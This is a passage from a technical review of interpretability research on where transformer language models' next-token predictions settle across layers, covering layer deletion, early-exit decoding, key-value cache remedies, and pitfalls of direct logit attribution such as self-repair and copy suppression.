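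This measure is suitable for choosing which layers to delete, but it doesn't test whether a prediction has settled. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the math problems by about 25%, so the layer has negative relevance even though it must have been changing many of the model's answers. A layer could also have zero relevance if removing it corrected some answers and made equally many others wrong. To test settling, a study should count how often the model gives the same answer with and without the layer.

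### Deleting layers

Several studies first posted in 2024 deleted layers from trained models. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but its math performance dropped. Lad and colleagues found that skipping a layer or swapping two neighboring ones does little harm, except near the start and end of the network. Csordás and colleagues, who summarize both studies, note that such work consistently finds math to be the exception.

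Gromov and colleagues found that performance on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they began deleting layers from Llama 2 70B, while MMLU scores held up. They suggested that this may be because math problems need intermediate results, so each layer has to build on earlier ones, while recalling a fact takes fewer steps. However, they used cosine scores to choose which layers to delete, as did *ShortGPT*, another deletion study from the same year.

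Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3 8B and got the same pattern when they used cosine scores. They then deleted layers one at a time, choosing each by how much accuracy its removal lost on the task's training questions and measuring again after every deletion. With this method, the model stayed above 75% accuracy on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers gone, and it lost little accuracy on GSM8K after two deletions. HellaSwag had therefore seemed to need every layer largely because the earlier tests deleted the wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K still fell sooner than on the other two tasks.

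The form of the answers could also explain part of the remaining gap. An MMLU answer is one choice out of four, and a model can lose much of its confidence and still make the same choice. GSM8K answers run to more than a hundred tokens, and one wrong digit can make everything after it wrong. GSM8K scores would therefore fall further than MMLU scores even if deleting layers did the same damage to each token. Testing on math problems with single-token answers would help separate the two explanations.

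When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B, the method of choosing layers mattered a great deal:

| How they chose what to remove | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 70.0% |
| Accuracy, separately for each test | 67.5% |
| Accuracy, on a mix of all eight tests | 65.0% |
| Cosine score, separately for each test | 59.5% |
| Accuracy, on general web text | 50.2% |

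The last row shows the risk of generalizing from one kind of text, since layers that contributed little on web text were essential for the tests. Likewise, a prediction that seems settled by layer 25 on one dataset may need more layers on another.

Many deletion studies briefly retrain the shortened model, a step called healing. When the researchers removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the model, how they chose the layers made little difference, and even random choices did well. When they removed half the layers, the choice mattered again. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the retrained models scored 42.2 with accuracy-based choices, 31.2 with cosine scores and 20.5 with random choices.

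If retraining can compensate for the loss of randomly chosen layers, a good score after retraining is not evidence that the original model didn't use the removed layers, because the remaining layers may have learned to replace them. Only results from before retraining can show where the original model's predictions settled.

### Letting each token stop at its own layer

A deleted layer is missing for every token, including those that need it. Early-exit systems instead decide token by token. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, describe the usual rule. After each layer, the system computes a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system outputs that layer's top token, and if not, it runs the next layer. They tested three scores:

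- the gap between the two highest probabilities in the layer's readout
- the cosine between the current stream and the stream one layer earlier
- the output of a small classifier trained to recognize when it is safe to stop

The cosine score has the weakness Hinostroza and colleagues proved. In the small example above, the cosine is almost exactly 1 after layer 2, but stopping there would skip the layer that determines the answer.

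Schuster and colleagues also measured how much computation a perfect confidence score could save. They stopped the model at the first layer whose top token matched the final one, which is possible only in an experiment because finding that layer requires running all of them. An eight-layer decoder needed an average of 1.53 layers per token to summarize news articles. Its summaries had a ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, of 38.24, compared with 38.32 for the full model. With realistic confidence scores, they report speedups of up to three times, with a statistical guarantee that quality stays within a chosen tolerance.

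These savings don't show where an ordinary model settles, because Schuster and colleagues trained every layer of this model to predict the next token. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) examined one coding prompt in Llama 1 7B, which had no such training. Tokens needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect rule for when to stop could save only about a quarter of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop, which looks easy to predict, needed all 32. For another token, "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, but a different word replaced it between layers 22 and 26 before it returned, so stopping during that interval would have produced the other word.

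LayerSkip trains models to depend less on their later layers. During training, it randomly skips layers, the later ones more often, and trains the shared unembedding to predict tokens from every layer's output. To avoid errors when generating text, the system uses the lower layers only to draft several tokens. The remaining layers then check the drafted tokens all at once, and the system corrects the first one that fails.

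Elhoushi and colleagues report speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times, depending on the task. Every token in the final text goes through the full check, so none skips the upper layers. The speedup comes from processing several tokens in parallel, which is faster than producing them one by one. The share of drafts that pass is still informative, because it measures the top-1 overlap at the exit layer on text the model writes itself.

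### Savings in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested early exit on newer models without retraining them. They stopped each model once the cosine similarity between a layer's logits and the final logits passed a threshold. They chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Like the perfect score in the earlier experiment, this rule requires knowing the final output.

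| Model | MMLU accuracy, full / early exit | Layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full / early exit | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% / 38% | 4.69% | 21% / 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% / 52% | 0.18% | 37% / 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% / 73% | 0.32% | 85% / 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 24% / 24% | 0% | 53% / 53% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41% / 39% | 0.10% | 54% / 51% | 0.62% |
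| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% / 69% | 7.26% | 61% / 57% | 4.48% |

The savings are tiny. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B lost about a fifth of its correct answers to skip 2% of its layers.

Wei and colleagues present these figures as an upper bound, but the bound applies only to this rule. A token may already be correct while the cosine is still below the threshold, so a rule that stopped when the top token matched could skip more layers.

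*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) used such a rule on Llama 3.2 1B and estimated that it could speed up the model 3.3 times on GSM8K, with a 6% loss in accuracy. Its readout included a trained layer, which also makes early predictions easier to read. Together, the two studies suggest that how early a model can stop depends at least as much on the readout and the stopping rule as on the model itself.

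The evidence for a decline across generations is also weaker than the title suggests. Llama 3 skipped less than Llama 2, but GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model, skipped the most. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the MLPs, yet the paper concludes from one model of each type that this design leaves less room for early exit than a standard transformer. Each dataset had only 100 questions, so the allowed loss was five answers.

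The training results are more convincing because they compare versions of the same model. In Pythia-12b, agreement between middle layers and the final output fell as training went on. In Qwen 3 4B, the instruction-tuned version's logits aligned with the final output at a later layer than the base model's. With more training, predictions may therefore reach their final form in later layers.

Early exits reduce accuracy even in a model trained for them. In *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025) let about half the tokens of a LayerSkip version of Llama 2 13B stop after layer 15 of 40. This saved about 32% of the layer computation, but accuracy fell from 26.4% to 21.6% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 43.0% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

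These savings are difficult to turn into speed when a server handles many requests at once. The server often spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and it has to read the upper layers' weights if even one token in the group needs them. If each of 64 tokens has an independent 90% chance of stopping early, all of them stop early in only about 0.1% of steps.

Making the whole group follow the majority avoids this, but it makes some tokens exit too early, and GSM8K accuracy in the test above dropped to 3.2%. DREX instead holds the tokens that need more layers, then runs the upper layers once for all of them. Its accuracy, 20.8% on GSM8K and 44.0% on BBH, stayed close to that of processing requests one at a time.

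### Missing keys and values

An attention head uses two vectors from each earlier position. The key determines how much weight the position gets, and the value determines what the head copies from it. Each layer computes its own keys and values from the residual stream at that layer, and the model stores them so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

A token that stops at layer 20 of 32 leaves no keys or values in layers 21 to 32 for later tokens to use. This matters only when tokens stop at different depths. If every token stops at layer 20, no token runs the later layers, so none needs the missing entries.

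Shen and Zou describe four existing remedies:

- *Copying the state upward* takes the stream at the exit layer and computes the missing keys and values from it, using each skipped layer's own matrices.
- *Recomputing* stores the stream at the exit layer and runs the skipped layers later, if another token needs them.
- *Restricting the order* lets each token stop no later than the one before it, so that no token needs entries that an earlier one lacks.
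- *Masking* hides the token from later ones in the layers it skipped.

Copying the state takes little compute. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) applies this copying to a model for controlling robots. Each skipped layer still normalizes the copied state, multiplies it by two matrices and applies the rotation that encodes position, but it leaves out the attention itself and the MLP, which account for most of a layer's computation.

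Schuster and colleagues' perfect-score experiment measures the harm from copying states, because every token was correct given the text so far and only the copied states differed from a normal run. The score fell only from 38.32 to 38.24. When they instead copied the exit layer's keys and values, rather than computing new ones from the copied state, the score fell to 23.02. Each layer has learned its own matrices, so keys made for layer 20 don't suit the heads in layer 25.

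This fits what Csordás and colleagues found, that what upper layers compute at one position matters little to later positions. An approximate state may be enough for the few things later tokens do need. But Schuster and colleagues used a model with a separate encoder, which processes the whole news article without skipping anything. Only the summary's own tokens had copied states, so copying did not affect the most important information, which came from the article. Csordás and colleagues skipped only one layer at a time. Neither result guarantees that copying is safe when tokens skip 25 of 40 layers, as in Liu and colleagues' test. Some of the accuracy lost in that test may come from poor copies and some from wrong tokens.

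Shen and Zou compared the speed of the four remedies on Llama 3.2 1B at similar accuracy. Masking did so much damage that tokens had to go through more layers to compensate. Recomputing used fewer layers per token, but filling the gaps offset much of the savings. Copying the state was slower in practice than restricting the order, although restricting the order prevents some tokens from stopping when they could. *FlexEE* (2026) focuses on models whose weights don't fit in fast memory. It proposes managing the stored states so that the system never has to load the skipped layers' weights for a token that has stopped.

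Shen and Zou's own system keeps a second, faster copy of each layer, with its weights stored in 4 bits. When a token exits, it passes through these copies instead of the original layers, and the copies produce the missing keys and values. These keys and values stay close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity above 0.97, and the system runs 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast as the full model. But every token still goes through a version of every layer, so the speedup shows that the upper layers tolerate lower precision, not that the prediction was finished before them.

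## Components whose direct contribution misleads

DLA and removal experiments often give different estimates of how much a component matters. A head may have a DLA of 2 for the winning token, but removing the head may lower that token's logit by only 0.8. Both numbers can be right, because DLA measures what the head wrote toward the token in the normal run, while removing the head also changes how the rest of the model behaves.

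*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the argument for DLA. With the final norm's scale held at its recorded value, the direct path is linear, so a component's DLA equals its direct effect exactly. DLA misleads when people use it to answer other questions, such as what the model would lose without the component or where the component's information came from. In a few cases, researchers know a component's role well enough to measure the error.

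### Heads that erase what earlier heads wrote

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer transformer called GELU-4L. They tracked how much of a component's output b remained in the residual stream a:

projection ratio = (a · b) ÷ (length of b)²

The ratio is about 1 if all of the output remains and about 0 if none does. For head 2 in layer 0, it is about 1 after the head writes and stays near 1 through layer 1. Attention in layer 2 then reduces it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads write in the opposite direction, and together they typically remove 90.7% of the earlier head's output.

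The researchers then removed the early head's output from the values that these six heads copy. The ratio stayed at 0.91 after layer 2, so most of the erasing is a response to the early head's output.

In DLA, the early head and the erasing heads both appear to have large effects. Janiak and colleagues measured their contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens, at every position in 30 texts. The two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what the early head seemed to add. (This is lower than 90.7% partly because it concerns one pair of tokens rather than the whole vector.)

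They also wrote prompts to exploit the problem. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top", and DLA shows the early head supporting "bottom". But the head's DLA hardly changed when the researchers replaced its input with the internal state from unrelated texts. The same swap strongly affected the other heads with high DLA.

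Janiak and colleagues conclude that the early head does not directly contribute to this prediction. The swap alone doesn't show that, because a head that raises the "bottom" logit in every text still contributes to it, as a constant bias would. The contribution matters little because layer 2 removes most of it.

On a layer curve, the pair produces a bump at layer 0 and a dip at layer 2. If the early head adds 1 to a logit difference and the erasing heads subtract 0.6, the lead in cumulative DLA starts at 1 and later shrinks to 0.4. Under a first-crossing rule, the prediction could therefore appear to settle at layer 0. From layer 2 onward, the cumulative curve is unaffected because it includes both terms.

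### Layers that oppose the one before

That result concerns one head in a very small model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern between whole layers of larger models. They measured the cosine between the updates of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's update tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi don't show this opposition. In the other five families, it is strongest in the first two thirds of the network and doesn't appear between layers further apart.

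Training produces the pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was missing 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the earlier layer's update before the next layer received it. The next layer opposed the update more strongly when they doubled it, and often wrote in the update's original direction when they removed it.

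Along the strongest directions of a layer's update, the next layer tends either to cancel the update almost completely or to reinforce it by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidates and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. For the "202" in "1,808,202", the candidates might be "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this explanation directly.

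These measurements concern the residual stream, so they don't show how much the corrections affect the logits. If contributions to the logits follow the same pattern and those of neighboring layers are equal in magnitude, each layer's contribution is about a fifth cancelled by the next layer. A layer's DLA would then overstate what remains by about a quarter.

The pattern would also change the baseline for cosine curves. With 48 equally long contributions at right angles to each other, cumulative DLA has a cosine of 0.71 with the final logits at half depth. If the contributions of neighboring layers in the first 32 layers have a cosine of −0.2 instead, the half-depth cosine falls to 0.64, because the early contributions partly cancel while the late ones don't. The prediction would seem to form later even though no late layer had changed. Summing the contributions within bands of several layers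 before plotting them would make the plot less misleading, since most of the cancellation would then happen inside a band.

### Heads that lower the leading token

Some heads lower a token's logit because earlier components already favor that token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how one such head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, behaves on ordinary text. In the paper's opening example, "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war" instead.

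The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the output, measured by KL divergence.

Most of this head's effect on the model's loss comes from its direct contribution to the logits, so DLA measures it well, but the sign of that contribution is hard to interpret. In the John and Mary task, the right answer is always a name already in the prompt, so the head suppresses it and looks harmful. On general text, the head lowers the model's loss, often because the copied token it suppresses is wrong.

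This head and a similar one in layer 11 probably cause the drop in the GPT-2 small layer curve after layer 9. On prompts where copying gives the wrong answer, the same heads would increase the right answer's lead. A study that uses only one type of prompt can therefore make a layer look as if it always helps or always hurts.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports a similar group in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, on the task of labelling a new item from examples. Twenty-four "brake" heads in layers 22 to 34 write against the most recent label in the prompt. Replacing their outputs with averages raised the right label's log-probability margin over the other label by 1.39 nats on average, almost tripling it, but also made the model more sensitive to the order of the examples, biasing it toward the most recent label.

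### What changes when a component is missing

A suppressing head's output depends on the predictions it suppresses. If the components that predict "love" stop doing so, the head no longer lowers the "love" logit, so the logit falls less than those components' DLA would suggest. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components change their output to make up for a missing one.

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On factual prompts, they compared each layer's DLA for the top token with the effect of replacing that layer's output with its output on another prompt. They expected the effect to be at least as large as the DLA, because the replacement should also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and the two measures agreed poorly except in late layers.

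"The Hydra Effect" describes an example in which replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. Later MLPs, which had been lowering the top token's logit, lowered it less once attention layer 18 stopped raising it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on the kind of text used in pretraining:

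self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head with a DLA of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes removing a helpful head raised the logit. Because of this variation, multiplying DLA by a fixed discount would not predict the effect of removing a head.

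Part of the compensation comes from a few neurons. In the last MLP of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. Such neurons often lower a token's logit in the normal run and lower it less when the head is removed. The neurons vary by prompt, so there is no fixed set to look for.

Other compensation comes from heads that do little until another component is removed. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the right name in the John and Mary task, weaker suppression by the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. Some "backup" heads, which had not been strongly negative before, also began to support the right name.

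These mechanisms look different on a layer curve. Suppose removing layer 30 from an invented model lowers a logit by 0.6. Layer 30 has a DLA of 2 in both cases below:

| Reason for the smaller effect | DLA of layer 31, normal run | DLA of layer 31, without layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 31 partly cancels layer 30 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Layer 31 acts as a backup | 0 | 1.4 |

DLA is correct about the normal run in both cases. In the first, that run already shows the cancellation, and adding the two layers' contributions gives the right figure of 0.6. In the second, only removing layer 30 reveals that layer 31 can take over.

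Rushing and Nanda suggest that backups might exist because many components can do the same job, and the first one to do it signals that the job is done. They found some support for this in the John and Mary task, where backup heads began copying names when given the residual stream that the main heads normally read. They also note that some basic kinds of head don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against the idea. If the idea is right, the layer where an answer first appears depends partly on which capable component comes first, and later backups may be just as able to write that answer.

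### Confidence and the final norm

Some self-repair needs no response from any later component. Rushing and Nanda found it even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where the attention part and the MLP run in parallel and only the final norm follows. Removing a head often shortens the final residual stream. The norm then divides by a smaller number, which makes all the remaining contributions larger. If S is the original scale and S′ is the scale after the removal, then

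change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, a head might have a DLA of 0.5 for a token whose centered logit is 15. If S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss and the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head contributes most, this effect offsets about 30% of its direct effect on average. They offer the figure as a rough indication because individual measurements vary so much.

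Using a logit difference avoids much of the problem. If the same token leads its rival by 2, the first term is only +0.04, and the lead falls by 0.47, close to the head's DLA of 0.5. Researchers can also keep the norm's scale fixed when they remove the head, as Rushing and Nanda recommend. They advise against replacing a head's output with zeros, because this tends to change the scale most.

The scale can also control a model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes neurons that write in directions the unembedding barely uses. They have almost no direct effect on any token, but they change the length of the residual stream and therefore the size of every logit.

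In an invented model with a stream of three numbers, the logit for "Italy" is four times the first normalized number and the logit for "Spain" is four times the second. The third number affects neither. Before the last neuron writes, the stream is (4, 2, 0). The neuron adds 6 to the third number:

| | Scale at that point | Lead of "Italy", logit lens | Lead of "Italy", cumulative DLA |
|---|---|---|---|
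| Before the neuron writes | 2.58 | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| After the neuron writes | 4.32 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

With only these two tokens, the neuron lowers the probability of "Italy" from 96% to 86%, but its DLA is zero. DLA divides the other components' contributions by the final scale of 4.32, so each is 40% smaller than it would have been without the neuron. The cumulative curve is flat at the neuron's layer, even though that layer changed the model's confidence.

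The logit lens does show the drop at that layer because it uses the norm's scale at each point. But any update that lengthens the stream can have the same effect, so a drop alone doesn't identify such a neuron. Removing the neuron and letting the norm recompute its scale tests whether the neuron is responsible.

Late layers can also reduce confidence by directly lowering the leading token's logit. Lv and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* that the last layer lowers the logits of correct answers, which they interpret as a correction for overconfidence. McGrath and colleagues likewise found late MLPs that lower the top token's logit.

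If the last layer cuts the top token's logit lead over the only other likely token from 5 to 3, the top token's probability falls from 99.3% to 95.3%. DLA correctly gives the layer a contribution of −2, but the layer didn't necessarily make the prediction worse. If the model is right in 95% of such cases, the lower probability is more accurate.

### Credit for the last component to write

Even without cancellation, DLA can credit later layers with work done earlier. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* splits the right label's margin exactly among Qwen3-4B's components. With twelve labelled examples in the prompt, that margin averages 0.68 nats. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributes 0.66 of this, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributes 0.14, and late MLPs contribute −0.11. These figures make the last six layers appear to do almost all the work.

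When the class changes, the margin moves by −1.33 nats, of which layers 30 to 35 contribute −1.12. The "reader" heads, which collect the matching labels from the examples, contribute only −0.36, and the late MLPs move the margin 0.25 in the opposite direction.

When the researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 21 to 29 in the normal run with those from a run with a query of the other class, the margin moved by −1.10. That is 83% of the full change, although the readers write only about 27% of it directly. Replacing the outputs of just two heads, in layers 22 and 23, produced 40% of the change. These heads compute the class of the new item, and later heads use that to find the right label.

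The two sets of percentages can overlap, so they aren't shares of one total. Inserting an early component's output also changes what the later layers write, so the same part of the margin can be counted for both the early component that caused it and the later one that wrote it.

To find out how the readers' output reaches the logits, the researchers inserted the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt in which the examples' classes had changed. They then repeated this while keeping the inputs to late layers as they were in the normal run. The late layers were 30 to 35 in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, and 22 to 27 in Llama-3.2-3B. These are the changes in margin, in nats, for prompts with rare words as labels:

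| Model | Readers' outputs inserted | Late attention inputs also fixed | Late attention and MLP inputs also fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −1.08 | −0.81 | −0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −2.16 | −1.38 | −0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.86 | −1.02 | −1.09 |

In Qwen and SmolLM3, a little over a third of the effect remains when the late layers can't respond, so most of it normally passes through them. In Llama, all of the effect remains. Its readers affect the logits without going through later layers, perhaps because some of these readers are already in the last few layers.

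DLA would therefore attribute much more of the prediction to Llama's readers than to Qwen's, although they do a similar job. Comparing the two models' layer curves could suggest that Qwen finds the answer later, but part of the difference is due to Qwen using additional layers to write the answer out. Inserting outputs from another run can separate finding the answer from writing it out, but this requires a pair of prompts that differ in the right way.

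The late MLPs in Qwen are harder to interpret. Their DLA opposed the change of class, but fixing their inputs reduced the readers' effect, which suggests that they also pass on some of that effect. The two experiments used different prompts, so the results need not conflict. One layer could also both oppose the change and pass on part of the readers' effect, in which case its DLA shows only the net effect.

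### Opposite contributions inside one layer

*Sparse Readout Prism* gives an example of how large the hidden amounts can be. It represents each token's unembedding column as a combination of features that related tokens share, such as a feature for words about checking, and then splits a layer's DLA among these features.

A layer's small net contribution can hide large contributions that offset each other. When Qwen3.5-2B is given the prompt "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to", the logit for "verify" is 4.31 higher than the logit for "assume". The last layer contributes only 0.7 of that difference. Within that layer, features for verifying and checking contribute +3.5, but features for "assume" and related verbs, along with various others, offset most of it.

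A layer curve can show a small step even when the layer writes strongly in both directions. The layer may be strengthening a group of related words while also raising the alternatives. Removing the entire layer might not reveal this either, because it tests only the net effect.

The figure of +3.5 is less certain than the net of +0.7. A layer has one total contribution to a given logit difference, but that total can be divided into features in many ways. The same +0.7 could be 3.5 − 2.8 in one set of features and 1.5 − 0.8 in another. *Sparse Readout Prism* acknowledges that two sets of features can reproduce the same score while dividing it differently.

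The features also overlap. When the researchers removed individual feature directions in Qwen3.5-2B, scores changed by about a third more than the features' contributions predicted, mainly because removing one direction also affected others. Some of the apparent cancellation may therefore depend on the choice of features. The example uses a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often a small layer total is the sum of large opposing parts.

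Splitting a layer into its heads and MLP avoids this ambiguity, because the model computes those outputs separately. In Qwen3-4B, for example, brakes and copier heads occupy some of the same late layers, and their contributions can have opposite signs. A study could report the net contribution of a layer's heads and MLP alongside the sum of their absolute contributions. If the net is 0.1 and the absolute sum is 4, it would be a mistake to call the layer inactive.

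## Whether harder tasks settle later

A layer can only use what earlier layers have computed. If one question takes more steps than another, and each step needs the result of the one before, the model has to finish the longer chain at a later layer. If the settling layer tracks this computation, it should therefore come later for harder tasks.

The difference may be small, though. A model that has to combine ten family relations can combine neighboring pairs in parallel, then pair up the results, and so on, which takes four rounds instead of nine. A model that writes out its reasoning may need no extra depth, because it can write more tokens for a harder problem, and each token gets its own pass through all the layers.

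### Depth scores on harder questions

Csordás and colleagues looked for extra depth by reusing their experiment on how skipping a layer affects later tokens. They averaged each layer's effect over the layers above it, then combined the averages into a depth score:

depth score = sum of (layer number × layer's effect) ÷ sum of all layers' effects

In a four-layer model, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 20/10 = 2. If a harder question raised the last two effects to 3 and 2, the score would be 27/12 = 2.25.

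They computed the score on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions chain two to four facts, or hops. Asking for the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands, for example, would take two hops. With 20 random examples per level, the score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops in Llama 3.1 70B. The 8B version and three Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

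A flat depth score doesn't show that predictions settle at the same layer, because the score measures only a layer's influence on later tokens. If a harder question needed ten more layers at the position that predicts the answer, and those layers affected nothing else, the score would stay the same. The score would also stay the same if a harder question doubled every layer's effect.

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average vector, erasing what it held about that token. If the answer doesn't change, it no longer depends on that token's stream beyond that layer. On an arithmetic problem, all the tokens remained important until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and those used in later steps didn't stay important for more layers than the rest. Qwen 3 models used tokens up to higher layers, but they didn't use more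 layers for later steps either.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models don't build later steps on the results of earlier ones. But erasing a token's stream only tests how long other positions read from it. The model could copy all the numbers to the last position by the middle layers, then do the steps there in order. Erasing the original tokens' streams in the upper half of the layers would then have no effect, even though the calculation was still going on.

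Hu and colleagues, whose lens measures do compare readouts with the final output, also found similar depths on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24. Under their KL rule, the depth for AIME24's competition problems was later than for HellaSwag in all the 1.5B and 14B models, the same in the 7B models and earlier in the 32B models. No difference exceeded four layers.

These measures average over all the tokens in an answer, and most of those tokens may be easy even when the problem is hard. If 20 tokens in a 200-token solution settle ten layers later than they would in an easier problem, the average moves by only one layer.

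### Frequent words and default guesses

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reaches the opposite conclusion by sorting tokens into types. The researchers applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each prediction on Wikipedia text, they recorded the first layer at which the model's final top token ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. The paper calls this complexity-driven depth use.

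The same paper also has evidence for another explanation, that early readouts favor frequent words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens account for over 75% of top predictions after the first layer but only about a third of final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions change by the final layer. First-layer predictions outside the thousand most frequent tokens change nearly every time.

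A frequent word can match a model's default guess before the model has processed the context. Suppose a model's readout shows "the" on every prompt until layer 20, when information about the context arrives. A final prediction of "the" would count as settled at layer 1, while a final prediction of "dog" would count as settled at layer 20. The model may have done the same work in both cases, but in the first case the work confirmed the default.

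The stays rule can't separate a default guess from a computed answer, because a default guess that turns out to be right never loses first place. The paper reports a similar pattern when it records the last crossing instead of the first, but this check has the same limitation. Averages also hide the difference, since a mean of layer 5 for determiners could come from three quarters of them settling at layer 1 and a quarter at layer 17.

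The early guesses do reflect some information about the input, however. About 20% of those from the top ten match the final prediction, while a readout that always showed "the" would probably match it less than 10% of the time, since "the" makes up 4% to 5% of the text. The early layers already have the current token, and "the" is a better guess after "in" than after another "the". Making that distinction requires only statistics about pairs of tokens, which the model can use without any layers.

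In the copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, rare words settled later than common ones although the task was the same, which supports the default-guess explanation. A similar test of *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* would keep the predicted word the same and vary how much context is needed to predict it. Researchers could compare places where "the" is easy to predict from the previous word with places where only an earlier sentence makes "the" more likely than "a". If "the" settled at the same layer in both, the gap between determiners and nouns would be weak evidence about computation.

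The paper does test whether the tuned lens itself creates the preference for frequent words. In one check, the average probability that the lens gave each token in early layers matched the average at the final layer, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens too little probability. A lens with no information about the prompt would also pass this check, because its best prediction would always be the average.

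In a stronger check, the researchers retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight in the training loss. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, which makes it less likely that the loss function alone produced the pattern. But the other frequent words kept their full weight, and a lens that raises the logits of words such as "a" might also raise the logit of "the" if their unembedding columns are similar. Lowering the weight of all ten most frequent tokens together would be a better test.

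The confound remains even if the lens is accurate, because early layers may really favor "the", which would give it a head start over "dog".

### From options to an answer

The paper also covers tasks with a fixed set of answers. On MMLU questions, the four option letters rise to the top of the tuned lens's ranking by about the middle of the model, but their order keeps changing in later layers. The researchers suggest that the model first collects the valid options, which is the easier part, and then chooses between them.

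A patching experiment tested this by taking the residual stream at the answer position in a sentiment task, where the answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserting it at the same layer while Pythia-6.9B was answering an MMLU question. After an early patch, the model still answered with an MMLU letter, so enough information and enough layers remained to find the letters. After a later patch, it answered "positive" or "negative".

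The switch happened close to the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options at the top, as it also did in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. The two were not close in Llama 3 8B, where the lens often put "neutral" or a lowercase letter among the top tokens. This delayed the transition to only valid options under the paper's strict definition, even though most valid options had appeared earlier.

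The patching doesn't depend on the lens, so it is good evidence that the kind of answer becomes fixed before the output layer. It doesn't show that predictions settle later on harder questions, because the researchers didn't compare easy and hard MMLU questions.

### Longer answers and longer chains of facts

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also used facts from MQuAKE with answers of one to three tokens, such as "New York City". In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer reached rank 1 around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. One-token answers reached rank 1 around layer 15.

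This fits the idea that choosing an answer takes more computation than completing it. But "City" is a likely continuation of "New York" in almost any context, so local word statistics are again part of the reason it appears early. The three averages also come from different sets of prompts, with 409 for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third. Following the same facts through all three tokens would give a cleaner comparison.

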